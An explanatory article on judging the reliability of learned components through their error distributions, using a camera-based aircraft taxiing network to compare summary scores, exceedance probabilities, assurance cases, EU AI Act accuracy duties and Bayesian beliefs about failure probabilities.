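# Error distributions as evidence that a learned component is reliable

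## What is an error distribution, and what does a reliability claim say?

An error distribution describes how probable each size of error is when an instrument or program estimates a quantity. Engineers have long drawn up such distributions for ordinary sensors. They now also need them for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour they fit to data instead of writing by hand. One example is a neural network that estimates a position from a photograph. Such a network is nearly always slightly wrong and sometimes very wrong, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to state how large its errors may be and how often large ones may occur.

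How much an error matters depends on the use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to gather evidence about learned components, contrasts an out-of-focus photo from a smart camera, which the owner can delete, with a comparable mistake in a medical diagnosis or a self-driving car, which can injure someone. The standard definition of reliability, from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is "continuity of correct service". A reliability claim is a statement about how far a component or system will keep providing that service.

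### An aircraft that steers by camera

In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis without a pilot. A camera on the wing points towards the nose and sends each image to a convolutional neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the nose wheel's distance from the runway centreline, negative on the left and positive on the right. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai describe a version whose network also estimates the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller with no learned parts turns the estimates into steering commands. The aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline.

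An error in the network's estimate can steer an aircraft off course. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), another study of the same problem, describes a Cessna 208B that rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second. Its controller sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the estimated position minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. If the aircraft is on the centreline and points straight ahead, but the network estimates its position as +0.5 metres, the controller sets the steering angle to −0.37 instead of zero, and the aircraft turns away from the centreline.

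From here on, the network's "error" means its estimate minus the true value. This follows measurement science, where JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines *measurement error* as "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value". The network's error is different from the aircraft's "cross-track error", which is what engineers call its distance from the centreline. If the aircraft is 1.7 metres left of the line and the network puts it 0.4 metres left, the cross-track error is −1.7 metres and the network's error is −0.4 − (−1.7) = +1.3 metres. In the 2020 paper, Asaadi and colleagues keep separate symbols for the true and the estimated cross-track error, but usage varies. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which has the same taxiing task, uses "error" to mean that the aircraft has strayed too far from the centreline. Avižienis and colleagues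 use it to mean a faulty state inside a system that may lead to a failure, which need not be a number.

The 2-metre limit applies to the aircraft's position, and other studies of the task use different limits. Boeing, which supplied the network for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), asked for 1.5 metres. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), the aircraft violates safety only when it leaves the runway, 10 metres from the centreline. None of these limits applies to the network's own error, and Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for the network in their component study. A "failure" here means an error that breaks a stated requirement, so the network can have errors but no failures until somebody sets a limit on its error. The calculations below assume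 a limit of 1 metre, chosen only for illustration.

### Ten errors and their distribution

The following ten images and their values, in metres, are invented.

| Image | True position | Estimate | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
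| 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 7 | −1.7 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −2.3 | −2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.50 |

The aircraft is outside its 2-metre limit in image 10, where the network is nearly right, and inside the limit in image 7, where the network is badly wrong.

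Filling in the "Error" column requires the true position. A flight simulator provides it, because the program that draws the runway also stores the aircraft's coordinates. In operation, the true position may be unavailable, so it is often impossible to compute the errors that matter most.

In ascending order, the errors are −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.3 metres. *Related Distributions*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the standard ways to describe a distribution, several of which are equivalent. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), is the probability that the error is at most x. Seven of the ten errors are at most 0.3 metres, so F(0.3) = 0.7 for this list. A quantile is the reverse, the value of x that corresponds to a given probability. Here the 0.7 quantile is 0.3 metres and the 0.9 quantile is 0.5 metres.

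Subtracting F(x) from 1 gives the probability that the error is greater than x, which reliability engineers call the survival function. Its value at a limit is an exceedance probability. A taxiing aid can be wrong in either direction, so the useful exceedance probability is the one for the absolute error. One absolute error in ten is above 1 metre, so the probability of exceeding a 1-metre limit is 0.1.

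The density describes how concentrated probability is around each value. The area under the density curve between two values is the probability that the error falls between them. The density at a single value is not a probability, since an error that can take any value on a continuous scale has zero probability of being exactly 0.3 metres. Six of the ten errors are above 0 and no greater than 0.5 metres, so the average density over that range is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 per metre. The density can exceed 1 because only the area under the curve cannot.

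A summary score compresses the list into one number. The mean is the sum divided by ten, 0.3 metres, so on average this network places the aircraft 0.3 metres too far to the right. The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. The ten squared distances add up to 1.6, so the variance is 0.16 square metres, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.4 metres. (Statisticians who use a sample to estimate the variance of a larger population usually divide by nine instead of ten, which gives about 0.18.)

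Errors to the left and to the right cancel in the mean. Two common scores prevent this by removing the sign first. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, gives their formulas, which for n errors e₁ to eₙ are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}$$

The mean absolute error of the list is 3.6 / 10 = 0.36 metres. The root-mean-square error is the square root of 2.50 / 10, which is 0.5 metres. Because squaring gives large errors more weight, image 7 accounts for about a third of the total absolute error but two thirds of the total squared error. Hodson subtracts the prediction from the observation, the reverse of the order used here, which would change the sign of the mean error but neither of these scores.

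### Two kinds of uncertainty

The errors in the list differ because the images differ. One image has a worn centreline, another has fog or a low sun, and the network's errors are larger on some of these than on others. The network itself adds no randomness, because its parameters are fixed after training and, as Asaadi and colleagues note, the same image always produces the same output. Testing more images does not shrink the spread. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 metres, the standard deviation measured on ten thousand images will also be near 0.4 metres.

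Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. After ten images, the tester knows very little about how often the network errs by more than 1 metre. A network that makes such errors on only 2 per cent of images would produce at least one in ten randomly drawn images about 18 per cent of the time, so the single large error in the table could easily be bad luck, though it could also be typical. With ten thousand images, the tester could estimate the rate fairly well.

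Both kinds of uncertainty are written as probabilities, so they are easy to confuse. A distribution over many images mostly describes how the error varies between images. A single image taken from a single position has only one error, so a distribution for that error describes what the engineer does not know about it. Asaadi and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts such a distribution for each image. The predicted variance is zero on the images used to fit the model, where the error is already known, and can rise abnormally on images unlike those.

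### Claims, arguments and evidence

Numbers of this kind are used in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The assurance case generalises the safety case, which developers have used to persuade aviation regulators that new kinds of operation are safe when the regulations for them do not yet exist or are still in draft.

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as that the aircraft follows the runway centreline. That is too vague to test, so it is replaced with a narrower claim, such as that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the line for the whole taxi run. This depends partly on a claim about a component, that the network's estimates are accurate. The evidence for that might be a table like the one above with thousands of rows. The case also needs an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, because test results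 don't show that the network is accurate on a runway that looks quite different from those in the tests.

Asaadi and colleagues attach an assurance measure to some claims, which is a probability or distribution that quantifies the extent to which the claimed property holds. For the claim about the aircraft, the measure is the probability that its cross-track error stays within the limit. For the claim about the network's accuracy, they propose the density of its error. The two measures need not improve together, because an aircraft with an accurate network can still stray more than 2 metres from the line.

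Every probability in such a case refers to some population of inputs, and a claim about real use should refer to the inputs the system will meet. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), which takes the notion from earlier work on software reliability, argues that an assessment should model the profile explicitly, because the expected error can depend on it. Suppose that, of the ten images whose errors are given above, images 4, 7 and 9 show fog and the rest show clear weather. The mean absolute error is then about 0.77 metres in fog and 0.19 metres in clear weather. The same network would have an expected absolute error of about 0.21 metres at an airport with fog 5 per cent of the time and about 0.48 metres at one with fog half of the time.

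### Three forms of claim

The simplest reliability claim sets an upper limit on an average error, such as a mean absolute error below 0.4 metres over the operational profile. A single summary score is enough to check it. The ten errors have a mean absolute error of 0.36 metres, so they would pass. The testing stage that Ashmore and colleagues describe is close to this form. The developer runs the trained model on data kept apart from the training data, computes its error and compares the result with a performance requirement. If the model falls short, the developer collects more data or trains it again.

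A reliability claim can also set a limit on individual errors and a probability of staying within it, for example that the network's error is at most 1 metre on at least 95 per cent of images. Checking such a claim requires the relevant part of the error distribution, because an average doesn't show how many errors exceed the limit. Only 90 per cent of the ten errors are within 1 metre, so the list fails this test although it passed the one on the average. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* uses component claims of this kind, with bounds on the prediction error for stated levels of coverage, one of them 0.997. A claim about the aircraft's position can take the same form. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for testing neural networks by sampling, checks whether an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centreline has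 at least a 90 per cent probability of being within 1 metre of it after rolling 100 metres. The aircraft did not meet this requirement when random noise was added to the camera images.

Either claim can also come with a stated confidence, as in "with 95 per cent confidence, at least a given percentage of the errors lie within 1 metre". The percentage of errors within the limit is a property of the component on a given population, so a claim about it is either true or false. Asaadi and colleagues therefore assign a measure of either 0 or 1 to a claim that already contains a probability. The confidence describes how well limited evidence supports the claim. In classical statistics, 95 per cent confidence means that the method used to calculate the bound would give a true statement in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. Asaadi and colleagues use the Bayesian counterpart, a credible interval,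 which contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* gives claims of this form for networks that assign labels, each an upper bound on the probability of a wrong label at a stated confidence level. Nine of the taxiing network's ten errors were within 1 metre. If the ten images are independent random draws from the operational profile, the standard exact calculation for a proportion lets a tester claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at least about 60 per cent of all errors are within 1 metre.

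## Why might a single score be too little?

In 2019, Asaadi and colleagues held that the assurance measure for a component's accuracy should be the whole probability density of its error. They use a single probability for the claim about the aircraft's position, because that claim is either true or false. Accuracy can take many values, so they describe it with a distribution. They take the mean as the most likely error and the variance as the uncertainty about it.

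The advantage of a density is that an engineer can use it for any limit. If p is the density of the error e, and F is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that the error stays within a limit L on either side is

$$P(|e|\le L)=\int_{-L}^{L}p(x)\,dx=F(L)-F(-L)$$

The engineer need not choose L before the tests and can set a different limit for each side. If there is a ditch to the left of the taxiway and open grass to the right, the engineer can set a smaller limit for errors that would steer the aircraft towards the ditch. Asaadi and colleagues apply the formula to the density their model predicts for each image, but the arithmetic is the same for a density over a whole population of images. They also had a practical reason to report a distribution, since they had no limit on the network's error from which to calculate a single probability.

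The density leaves out the order in which errors occur. Asaadi and colleagues treat this as a separate property, stability, which is how much the network's error drifts over a sequence of images as the aircraft moves. Ten large errors scattered over a taxi run give the same density as ten in a row, but ten in a row are more likely to steer the aircraft off the centreline. Asaadi and colleagues propose a separate distribution for stability, but the 2019 study measures only accuracy.

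### Two components with the same root-mean-square error

Suppose a developer has to choose between two networks for the taxiing aid. Component A's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Component B is usually more accurate. Ninety-nine per cent of its errors come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The other 1 per cent come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 4 metres, as might happen if glare occasionally hid the centreline.

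The mean squared error of a mixture is the weighted average of the mean squared errors of its parts. For B this is 0.99 × 0.30² + 0.01 × 4² = 0.249 square metres, so its root mean squared error is 0.50 metres to two decimal places, the same as A's. The mean absolute error of a normal distribution with a mean of zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. This gives 0.40 metres for A and 0.80 × (0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 4) = 0.27 metres for B, so a developer who looked only at these two scores would choose B.

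Suppose that an error of more than 2 metres is dangerous. (This limit on the network's error is separate from the limit on the aircraft's position, which also happens to be 2 metres.) For A, 2 metres is four standard deviations, and a normal distribution produces errors that large in about 0.006 per cent of cases. For B, the accurate 99 per cent produce practically no dangerous errors. For the remaining 1 per cent, 2 metres is only half a standard deviation, and about 62 per cent of those errors exceed it. Dangerous errors therefore occur in about 0.6 per cent of all cases for B, almost 100 times as often as for A. In 10,000 images, B would make about 62 such errors and A would probably make one or none.

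| Limit on the absolute error | A exceeds it | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 32% | 10% |
| 1 m | 4.6% | 0.89% |
| 2 m | 0.006% | 0.62% |
| 3 m | 0.0000002% | 0.45% |

B is the better network if the limit is below about 1.3 metres, and A is better if it is above that. Both would pass the two tests applied earlier to the list of ten errors, because each has a mean absolute error below 0.4 metres (A only just) and an error of at most 1 metre on at least 95 per cent of images.

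### The case for a single failure probability

The example shows that the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error can mislead. But the probability of an error exceeding 2 metres, which revealed B's weakness, is also a single number, so the example doesn't show that the developer needs a density.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their reliability claims on a single score. They study classifiers, which assign a label to each input, and estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels an input drawn at random from the operational profile. A claim can then use the expected value of this probability or a confidence bound on it. The same method works for a network that estimates a distance once someone has set an error limit, because each test result then either stays within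 the limit or breaches it.

A failure probability is also what the rest of a safety analysis usually needs. Dong and colleagues start from a safety target for the whole system and work down to its components with fault-tree analysis, a method that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The calculation uses a probability for each failure, not a density. Safety targets in aviation have the same form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives the target for transport aircraft as no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Dong and colleagues add that every practical application tolerates some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a required threshold.

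Under two conditions, the rest of the distribution makes no difference at all. Suppose the limit L is fixed, every breach does the same harm c, and an error within the limit does none. The expected harm per image is then

$$c\times P(|e|>L)$$

Two components with the same probability of a breach are then equally good, however different their densities look.

The single probability also needs fewer assumptions. If a tester draws images independently from the operational profile, the number of breaches follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If B breaches the 2-metre limit on 62 of 10,000 images, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that B's breach rate is at most about 0.77 per cent.

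To get a density from the same 10,000 errors, the tester has to assume something about its shape, and the assumption may be wrong. If the tester assumed that B's errors were normal and fitted a mean and a standard deviation to them, the fitted distribution would be almost exactly component A's. The calculated probability of exceeding 2 metres would be 0.006 per cent, about a hundredth of the true figure, so this estimate of the full distribution would be worse evidence than a simple count of the errors above 2 metres.

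A tester can estimate the cumulative distribution function without assuming a shape for the error distribution by counting how many errors exceed each of many limits. But a confidence bound that holds at every limit at once is looser than a bound at one limit, so a tester who cares only about the 2-metre limit would lose precision without any benefit.

### Where a single failure probability falls short

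How much error a component can be allowed often depends on the situation. An aircraft that is already 1.5 metres to one side of the centreline can tolerate less error than one in the middle, and a narrow taxiway leaves less room than a wide runway. Valentin and colleagues study a landing system that estimates an aircraft's position by locating points such as the runway's corners in a camera image. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Closer in, the runway fills more of the image, and a two-pixel error shifts the estimate much less.

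If the developer had recorded only how often each network's error exceeded 1 metre, B would look five times better than A, and the record would not show that A is much better at a limit of 2 metres. The developer could fix this by recording a failure probability for each of several limits, but a table of those probabilities is already a coarse version of the error distribution.

Breaches also differ in how much harm they do. When A's error exceeds 2 metres, its average size is 2.1 metres. When B's does, the average is 4.6 metres. To take this into account, an engineer needs a function h(x) for the harm that an error of size x causes, and the expected harm is

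$$\int h(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

If harm is proportional to how far the error exceeds 2 metres, B's expected harm is about 2,200 times A's, although B breaches the limit only about 100 times as often. If harm is instead proportional to the square of the full error, the two networks are equally harmful and the root-mean-square error is the right score. If harm is proportional to the full absolute error, B is better and the mean absolute error is enough. A single score can therefore be enough if it matches the way harm depends on error.

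When a score has a reassuring name like "accuracy", it is easy to miss that it doesn't measure what matters. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. Separate failure probabilities for the two kinds of mistake would correct this without the need for a density.

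A component may also be used in a system that its developer did not have in mind. The studies of the taxiing task already set different limits on the aircraft's position, and each would lead to a different limit on the network's error. A supplier who recorded only how many errors exceeded 2 metres can't tell a customer how many exceeded 1 metre. With the individual errors, the supplier could count them without fitting a density. Neither record covers a change in the inputs, so a customer at a foggier airport would still need to know how the errors differ between fog and clear weather.

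### Which property each claim needs

For each form of claim, the table gives the property of the error distribution that a tester needs and the value of that property for each of the two networks.

| Claim about the network's error | Property needed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates do not lean to one side on average | Mean of the signed error | 0 m | 0 m |
| The average size of the error is below a stated figure | Mean absolute error | 0.40 m | 0.27 m |
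| Harm that grows with the square of the error is below a stated level | Root-mean-square error | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| The error rarely exceeds 2 metres | Exceedance probability at 2 metres | 0.006% | 0.62% |
| 99 per cent of errors are within a stated distance | 0.99 quantile of the absolute error | 1.29 m | 0.93 m |
| Errors beyond 2 metres are only slightly beyond it | Mean size of the errors beyond 2 metres | 2.1 m | 4.6 m |
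| The error will meet a limit that a later user chooses | Whole distribution | Normal | Mixture of two normals |

The claim about 99 per cent of errors makes B look better because nearly all of B's very large errors are in the other 1 per cent. A percentage that seems strict can still exclude the errors that cause accidents, so the percentage should be based on the level of risk acceptable for the system.

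The values in the table are exact because the two distributions are invented. With a real network, the tester has to estimate each property from a limited number of errors, and needs a bound on the property as well as an estimate to make a claim with confidence.

### Why testing cannot carry the case alone

Both sides of this disagreement rely on errors measured on test images. Valentin and colleagues argue that evaluation on data not used in training cannot be enough for an assurance case. They cite DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, under which testing is only one part of verification because it cannot show that errors are absent.

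They consider the problem especially serious for learned components. Engineers can trace conventional software back to a specification, but a network's behaviour comes from its training data. Its performance on a finite test set may be a poor guide to its performance on other inputs, and engineers can't easily tell from test results whether it has learned a general pattern or a coincidence in the data. A taxiing network might, for example, estimate its position from a row of lights beside the runway instead of from the centreline. Its errors would be small on every test image that showed the lights, and the full density of those errors would look as good as the summary score.

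Valentin and colleagues trained a landing network to locate four points on a runway, then looked for further evidence inside it by splitting its internal representation of each image into recurring features. Some features followed the runway's geometry, and others followed incidental aspects of the image such as haze or colour. The network's final layer placed almost all of its weight on the geometric features. They also built a monitor that can reject an estimate in flight if the network detects too few relevant features in the image.

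On an artificial test set, the monitor scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of acceptable images from unacceptable ones. This is again a summary score from a test set, so some of the same objections apply to it. Valentin and colleagues present their checks as necessary conditions, and a network could meet them and still make large errors. Their work supports the view that an assurance case needs several kinds of evidence. Asaadi and colleagues also held this view in 2020, describing assurance measures as one facet of the case, alongside structured arguments and the system's safety architecture.

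### What the EU AI Act requires providers to declare

The choice between a score and a distribution also arises in law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed uses in fields such as education and law enforcement, and AI in certain products that need a third-party safety assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies that develop the systems and place them on the market, must declare accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

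Article 15 does not name a metric, set a threshold or mention error distributions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs its intended task, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers. They expect prEN 18229-2, a European standard on accuracy and robustness now in preparation, to cover how providers select, measure and document metrics, and to leave the acceptable level of performance largely to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement authorities.

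If Article 15 applied to component B, its provider could truthfully declare a root-mean-square error of 0.5 metres. But the European Commission's *Article 13* page also requires the instructions to describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, so a provider who knew that glare caused B's large errors would have to say so. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the technical documentation must also justify the choice of metrics for the particular system. The root-mean-square error alone would be hard to justify for a use in which errors above 2 metres are dangerous.

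These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. A system on the market before its date will be subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for systems that public authorities use.

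Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to an aircraft's taxiing aid, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to civil aviation. Instead, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on accuracy, when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

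## What do the mean and the variance tell us?

A mean and a variance describe something that varies. In work on learned components, four different things can vary, so the two words have four meanings. An engineer who confuses these meanings can easily claim more than the evidence supports.

| What varies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The image, over a population of images | Bias, the average error | How much the error differs between images |
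| The possible error on one image | The predicted error | How unsure the engineer is of that prediction |
| The possible value of an unknown failure probability | The chance that the next use fails | How unsure the engineer is of the failure probability |
| The training run that produced the network | The average result of the training method | How much the result depends on chance during training |

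### Bias and spread over many images

The ten errors listed earlier have a mean of +0.3 metres, which is the network's bias on those images, and a variance of 0.16 square metres. A constant bias is easy to correct. Subtracting 0.3 metres from every estimate makes the mean error zero but leaves the variance at 0.16, because moving every error by the same amount does not change how far apart they are. The mean squared error is the squared mean plus the variance, so the correction reduces it from 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 square metres to 0.16, and reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.5 to 0.4 metres.

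The bias often varies. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) compares two networks for a camera-based taxiing system. One was good overall but had a small bias when the aircraft was left of the centreline. The other did better there but deviated substantially when the aircraft was well to the right. The paper proposes a monitor that switches to whichever network is better on the current side. The monitor doesn't have the true position, so its switching rules use the networks' own estimates.

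The law of total variance shows how such differences in bias add to the overall spread. Suppose that a proportion wₖ of the images come from condition k, where the error has mean μₖ and variance σₖ². The mean over all conditions, μ, is the weighted average of the μₖ. An error's distance from μ is its distance from the mean of its own condition plus the distance from that mean to μ:

$$e-\mu=(e-\mu_k)+(\mu_k-\mu)$$

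Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within one condition, μₖ − μ is a constant and e − μₖ averages zero, so the product averages zero as well. The average squared distance in condition k is therefore σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)², and averaging over all the conditions gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(e)=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{average variance within conditions}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the biases}}$$

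Suppose 90 per cent of the taxiing network's images show clear weather and 10 per cent show fog. In clear weather the network has no bias, but in fog it places the aircraft 1 metre too far to the right on average. The standard deviation of its error is 0.3 metres in both conditions. The overall bias is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 metres. The average variance within the two conditions is 0.3² = 0.09, and the difference in bias adds 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.18 square metres, half of which comes from the difference in bias.

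An engineer who had only the pooled figures might subtract 0.1 metres from every estimate. That would leave the variance at 0.18, and the errors in fog would still average 0.9 metres. If the aircraft could reliably detect fog, the engineer could instead subtract 1 metre in fog and nothing in clear weather, which would halve the variance without changing the network.

The pooled figures are also a poor guide to how often large errors occur. If the errors are normal within each kind of weather, nearly all errors above +2 metres occur in fog, where 2 metres is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. The network makes such an error on about 43 images in a million overall, and about 430 in a million on a foggy day. A normal distribution fitted to the pooled data, with a mean of 0.1 metres and a standard deviation of 0.42 metres, gives about 3.8 in a million, which is about an eleventh of the overall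 rate and less than a hundredth of the rate in fog.

### What a mean and a standard deviation guarantee

The fitted normal distribution goes wrong because many differently shaped distributions have the same mean and variance. Still, a mean and a variance do limit how common large errors can be, whatever the shape. Cantelli's inequality gives the limit for errors in one direction. For any distance t above the mean,

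$$P(e\ge\mu+t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}$$

For any number s that is zero or more, if e − μ is at least t, then (e − μ + s)² is at least (t + s)². The average of (e − μ + s)² is σ² + s², because e − μ averages zero. Since the square is never negative, it can reach (t + s)² in at most a fraction (σ² + s²)/(t + s)² of cases. Otherwise its average would be higher than σ² + s². Setting s = σ²/t makes this fraction smallest and gives Cantelli's bound.

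Suppose a network's errors have a mean of 0.2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. An error of +2 metres is 1.8 metres above the mean, so at most 0.16 / (0.16 + 3.24) = 4.7 per cent of errors can be that large. If the errors were normal, only 0.00034 per cent would be. Assuming normality therefore reduces the figure by a factor of nearly 14,000, and an engineer who assumes it needs evidence beyond the mean and the variance.

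The mean and variance alone cannot give a bound lower than 4.7 per cent, because one distribution with the same mean and variance reaches it exactly. In it, 4.7 per cent of the errors are +2 metres and all the others are about +0.11 metres. Real errors would take more than two values, but a network could come close to this distribution if it was nearly right on most images and followed the wrong painted line on the rest.

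The mean squared error is enough to bound the share of large errors in either direction. Here it is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2 square metres. Every error of 2 metres or more, left or right, has a square of at least 4, so at most 0.2 / 4 = 5 per cent of errors can be that large.

Guarantees of this kind are too weak for most safety claims. A network with the same bias would need a standard deviation below 2 centimetres for the mean and variance alone to guarantee that at most one error in 10,000 reaches +2 metres. If an engineer can also justify assuming that the density has a single peak, a sharper inequality lowers the 4.7 per cent bound to 2.1 per cent. A much tighter bound requires evidence about the tail itself, such as a curve fitted to the largest errors.

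### The predicted error on one image

Asaadi and colleagues treat the mean as the most likely error. This is correct for the normal distribution that their model gives for each image, because the density has its only peak at the mean. It is also correct for any other symmetric distribution with a single peak, but not for distributions in general.

Suppose an image shows two painted lines 4 metres apart, one of them the centreline. The engineer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the network has followed the centreline, giving an error near zero, and a 30 per cent chance that it has followed the other line, giving an error near +4 metres. The standard deviation around each value is 0.2 metres. The mean error is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 metres, but the engineer almost rules out an error close to that. The chance that the error lies within half a metre of the mean is less than 2 in 10,000. Under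 a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, it would be about 21 per cent.

Asaadi and colleagues also call the mean of the network's errors "most likely" before they assume any shape for the error distribution. Without such an assumption, the mean may not be the most likely error. In the fog example above, the mean error is 0.1 metres but the most common error is about zero.

For ordinary instruments, variance often describes precision, which is how much repeated readings of the same thing differ. An engineer can point a laser rangefinder at a wall, take a hundred readings and calculate their standard deviation. The same test on a trained network would always give zero, because the same image always produces the same estimate. Asaadi and colleagues conclude that precision has no meaningful interpretation for a single image. The zero is not a sign of quality, because on image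 7 of the ten listed earlier, all hundred estimates would be wrong by +1.3 metres.

A parked aircraft could take a hundred photographs instead of reusing one. Camera noise and moving clouds would make the photographs slightly different, so the network's estimates would differ too. The variance of those estimates would be informative only about a small population of similar images, and it would still not show how far the estimates are from the true value.

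Because the network is deterministic, how much of the error counts as bias and how much as variance depends on how finely an engineer sorts the images. In the fog example, sorting by weather attributes half of the variance to differences in bias, and sorting by time of day as well might attribute more. If every image, taken from a known position, counted as its own condition, the variance within each condition would be zero, and differences in bias would account for all of the variance. The variance that an engineer assigns to the error on a single image is therefore epistemic, and another engineer with better information could correctly assign a smaller one.

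### Beliefs about a failure probability

An engineer may also be unsure of a probability, such as the probability p that the network's error exceeds 2 metres on an image drawn at random from the operational profile. Nobody knows p exactly after a limited number of tests. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, use a density f(p) to describe what an expert believes about such a probability. They consider the probability that a system, such as a reactor's protection system, fails to respond to a demand. For the taxiing network, each image is a demand.

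If the expert knew that p was 0.001, the chance of failure on the next demand would be 0.001. When several values of p are possible, the chance is their average, weighted by how strongly the expert believes in each:

$$P(\text{next demand fails})=\int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp$$

The probability that the next demand fails is the mean of an expert's belief about p. Two experts whose beliefs have the same mean should therefore agree on this probability, even if one is much less certain about p.

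The variance matters when there is more than one demand. If demands fail independently for a given p, the chance that the next two both fail is the average of p², which equals the squared mean plus the variance. An expert who is certain that p is 0.003 should put this chance at 9 in a million. Another expert might be 99 per cent sure that p is 0.001 but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 0.201. The mean is again 0.003, but the chance that both demands fail is about 405 in a million. It is much higher because a first failure would be a strong sign that p is 0.201, which would make a second failure more likely.

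In practice, greater uncertainty about p usually raises the mean as well. A probability cannot be negative, so an expert who is very unsure about a small p must mostly be allowing for larger values. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expect a lopsided belief, and model it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of p is normal. If m is the median of p and σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, then

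$$\text{most likely value}=m\,e^{-\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad \text{mean}=m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

To show the practical effect, they use the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for computer-based safety systems. The levels run from 1 to 4 (strictest). For systems that rarely have to act, SIL 2 requires an average probability of failure on demand between 0.001 and 0.01, and SIL 1 between 0.01 and 0.1. The table below compares two lognormal beliefs that both have a median of 0.003.

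| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value of p | 0.0023 | 0.000055 |
| Median | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.0034 | 0.022 |
| Confidence that p is below 0.01 | 99% | 73% |
| Level that the mean falls in | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

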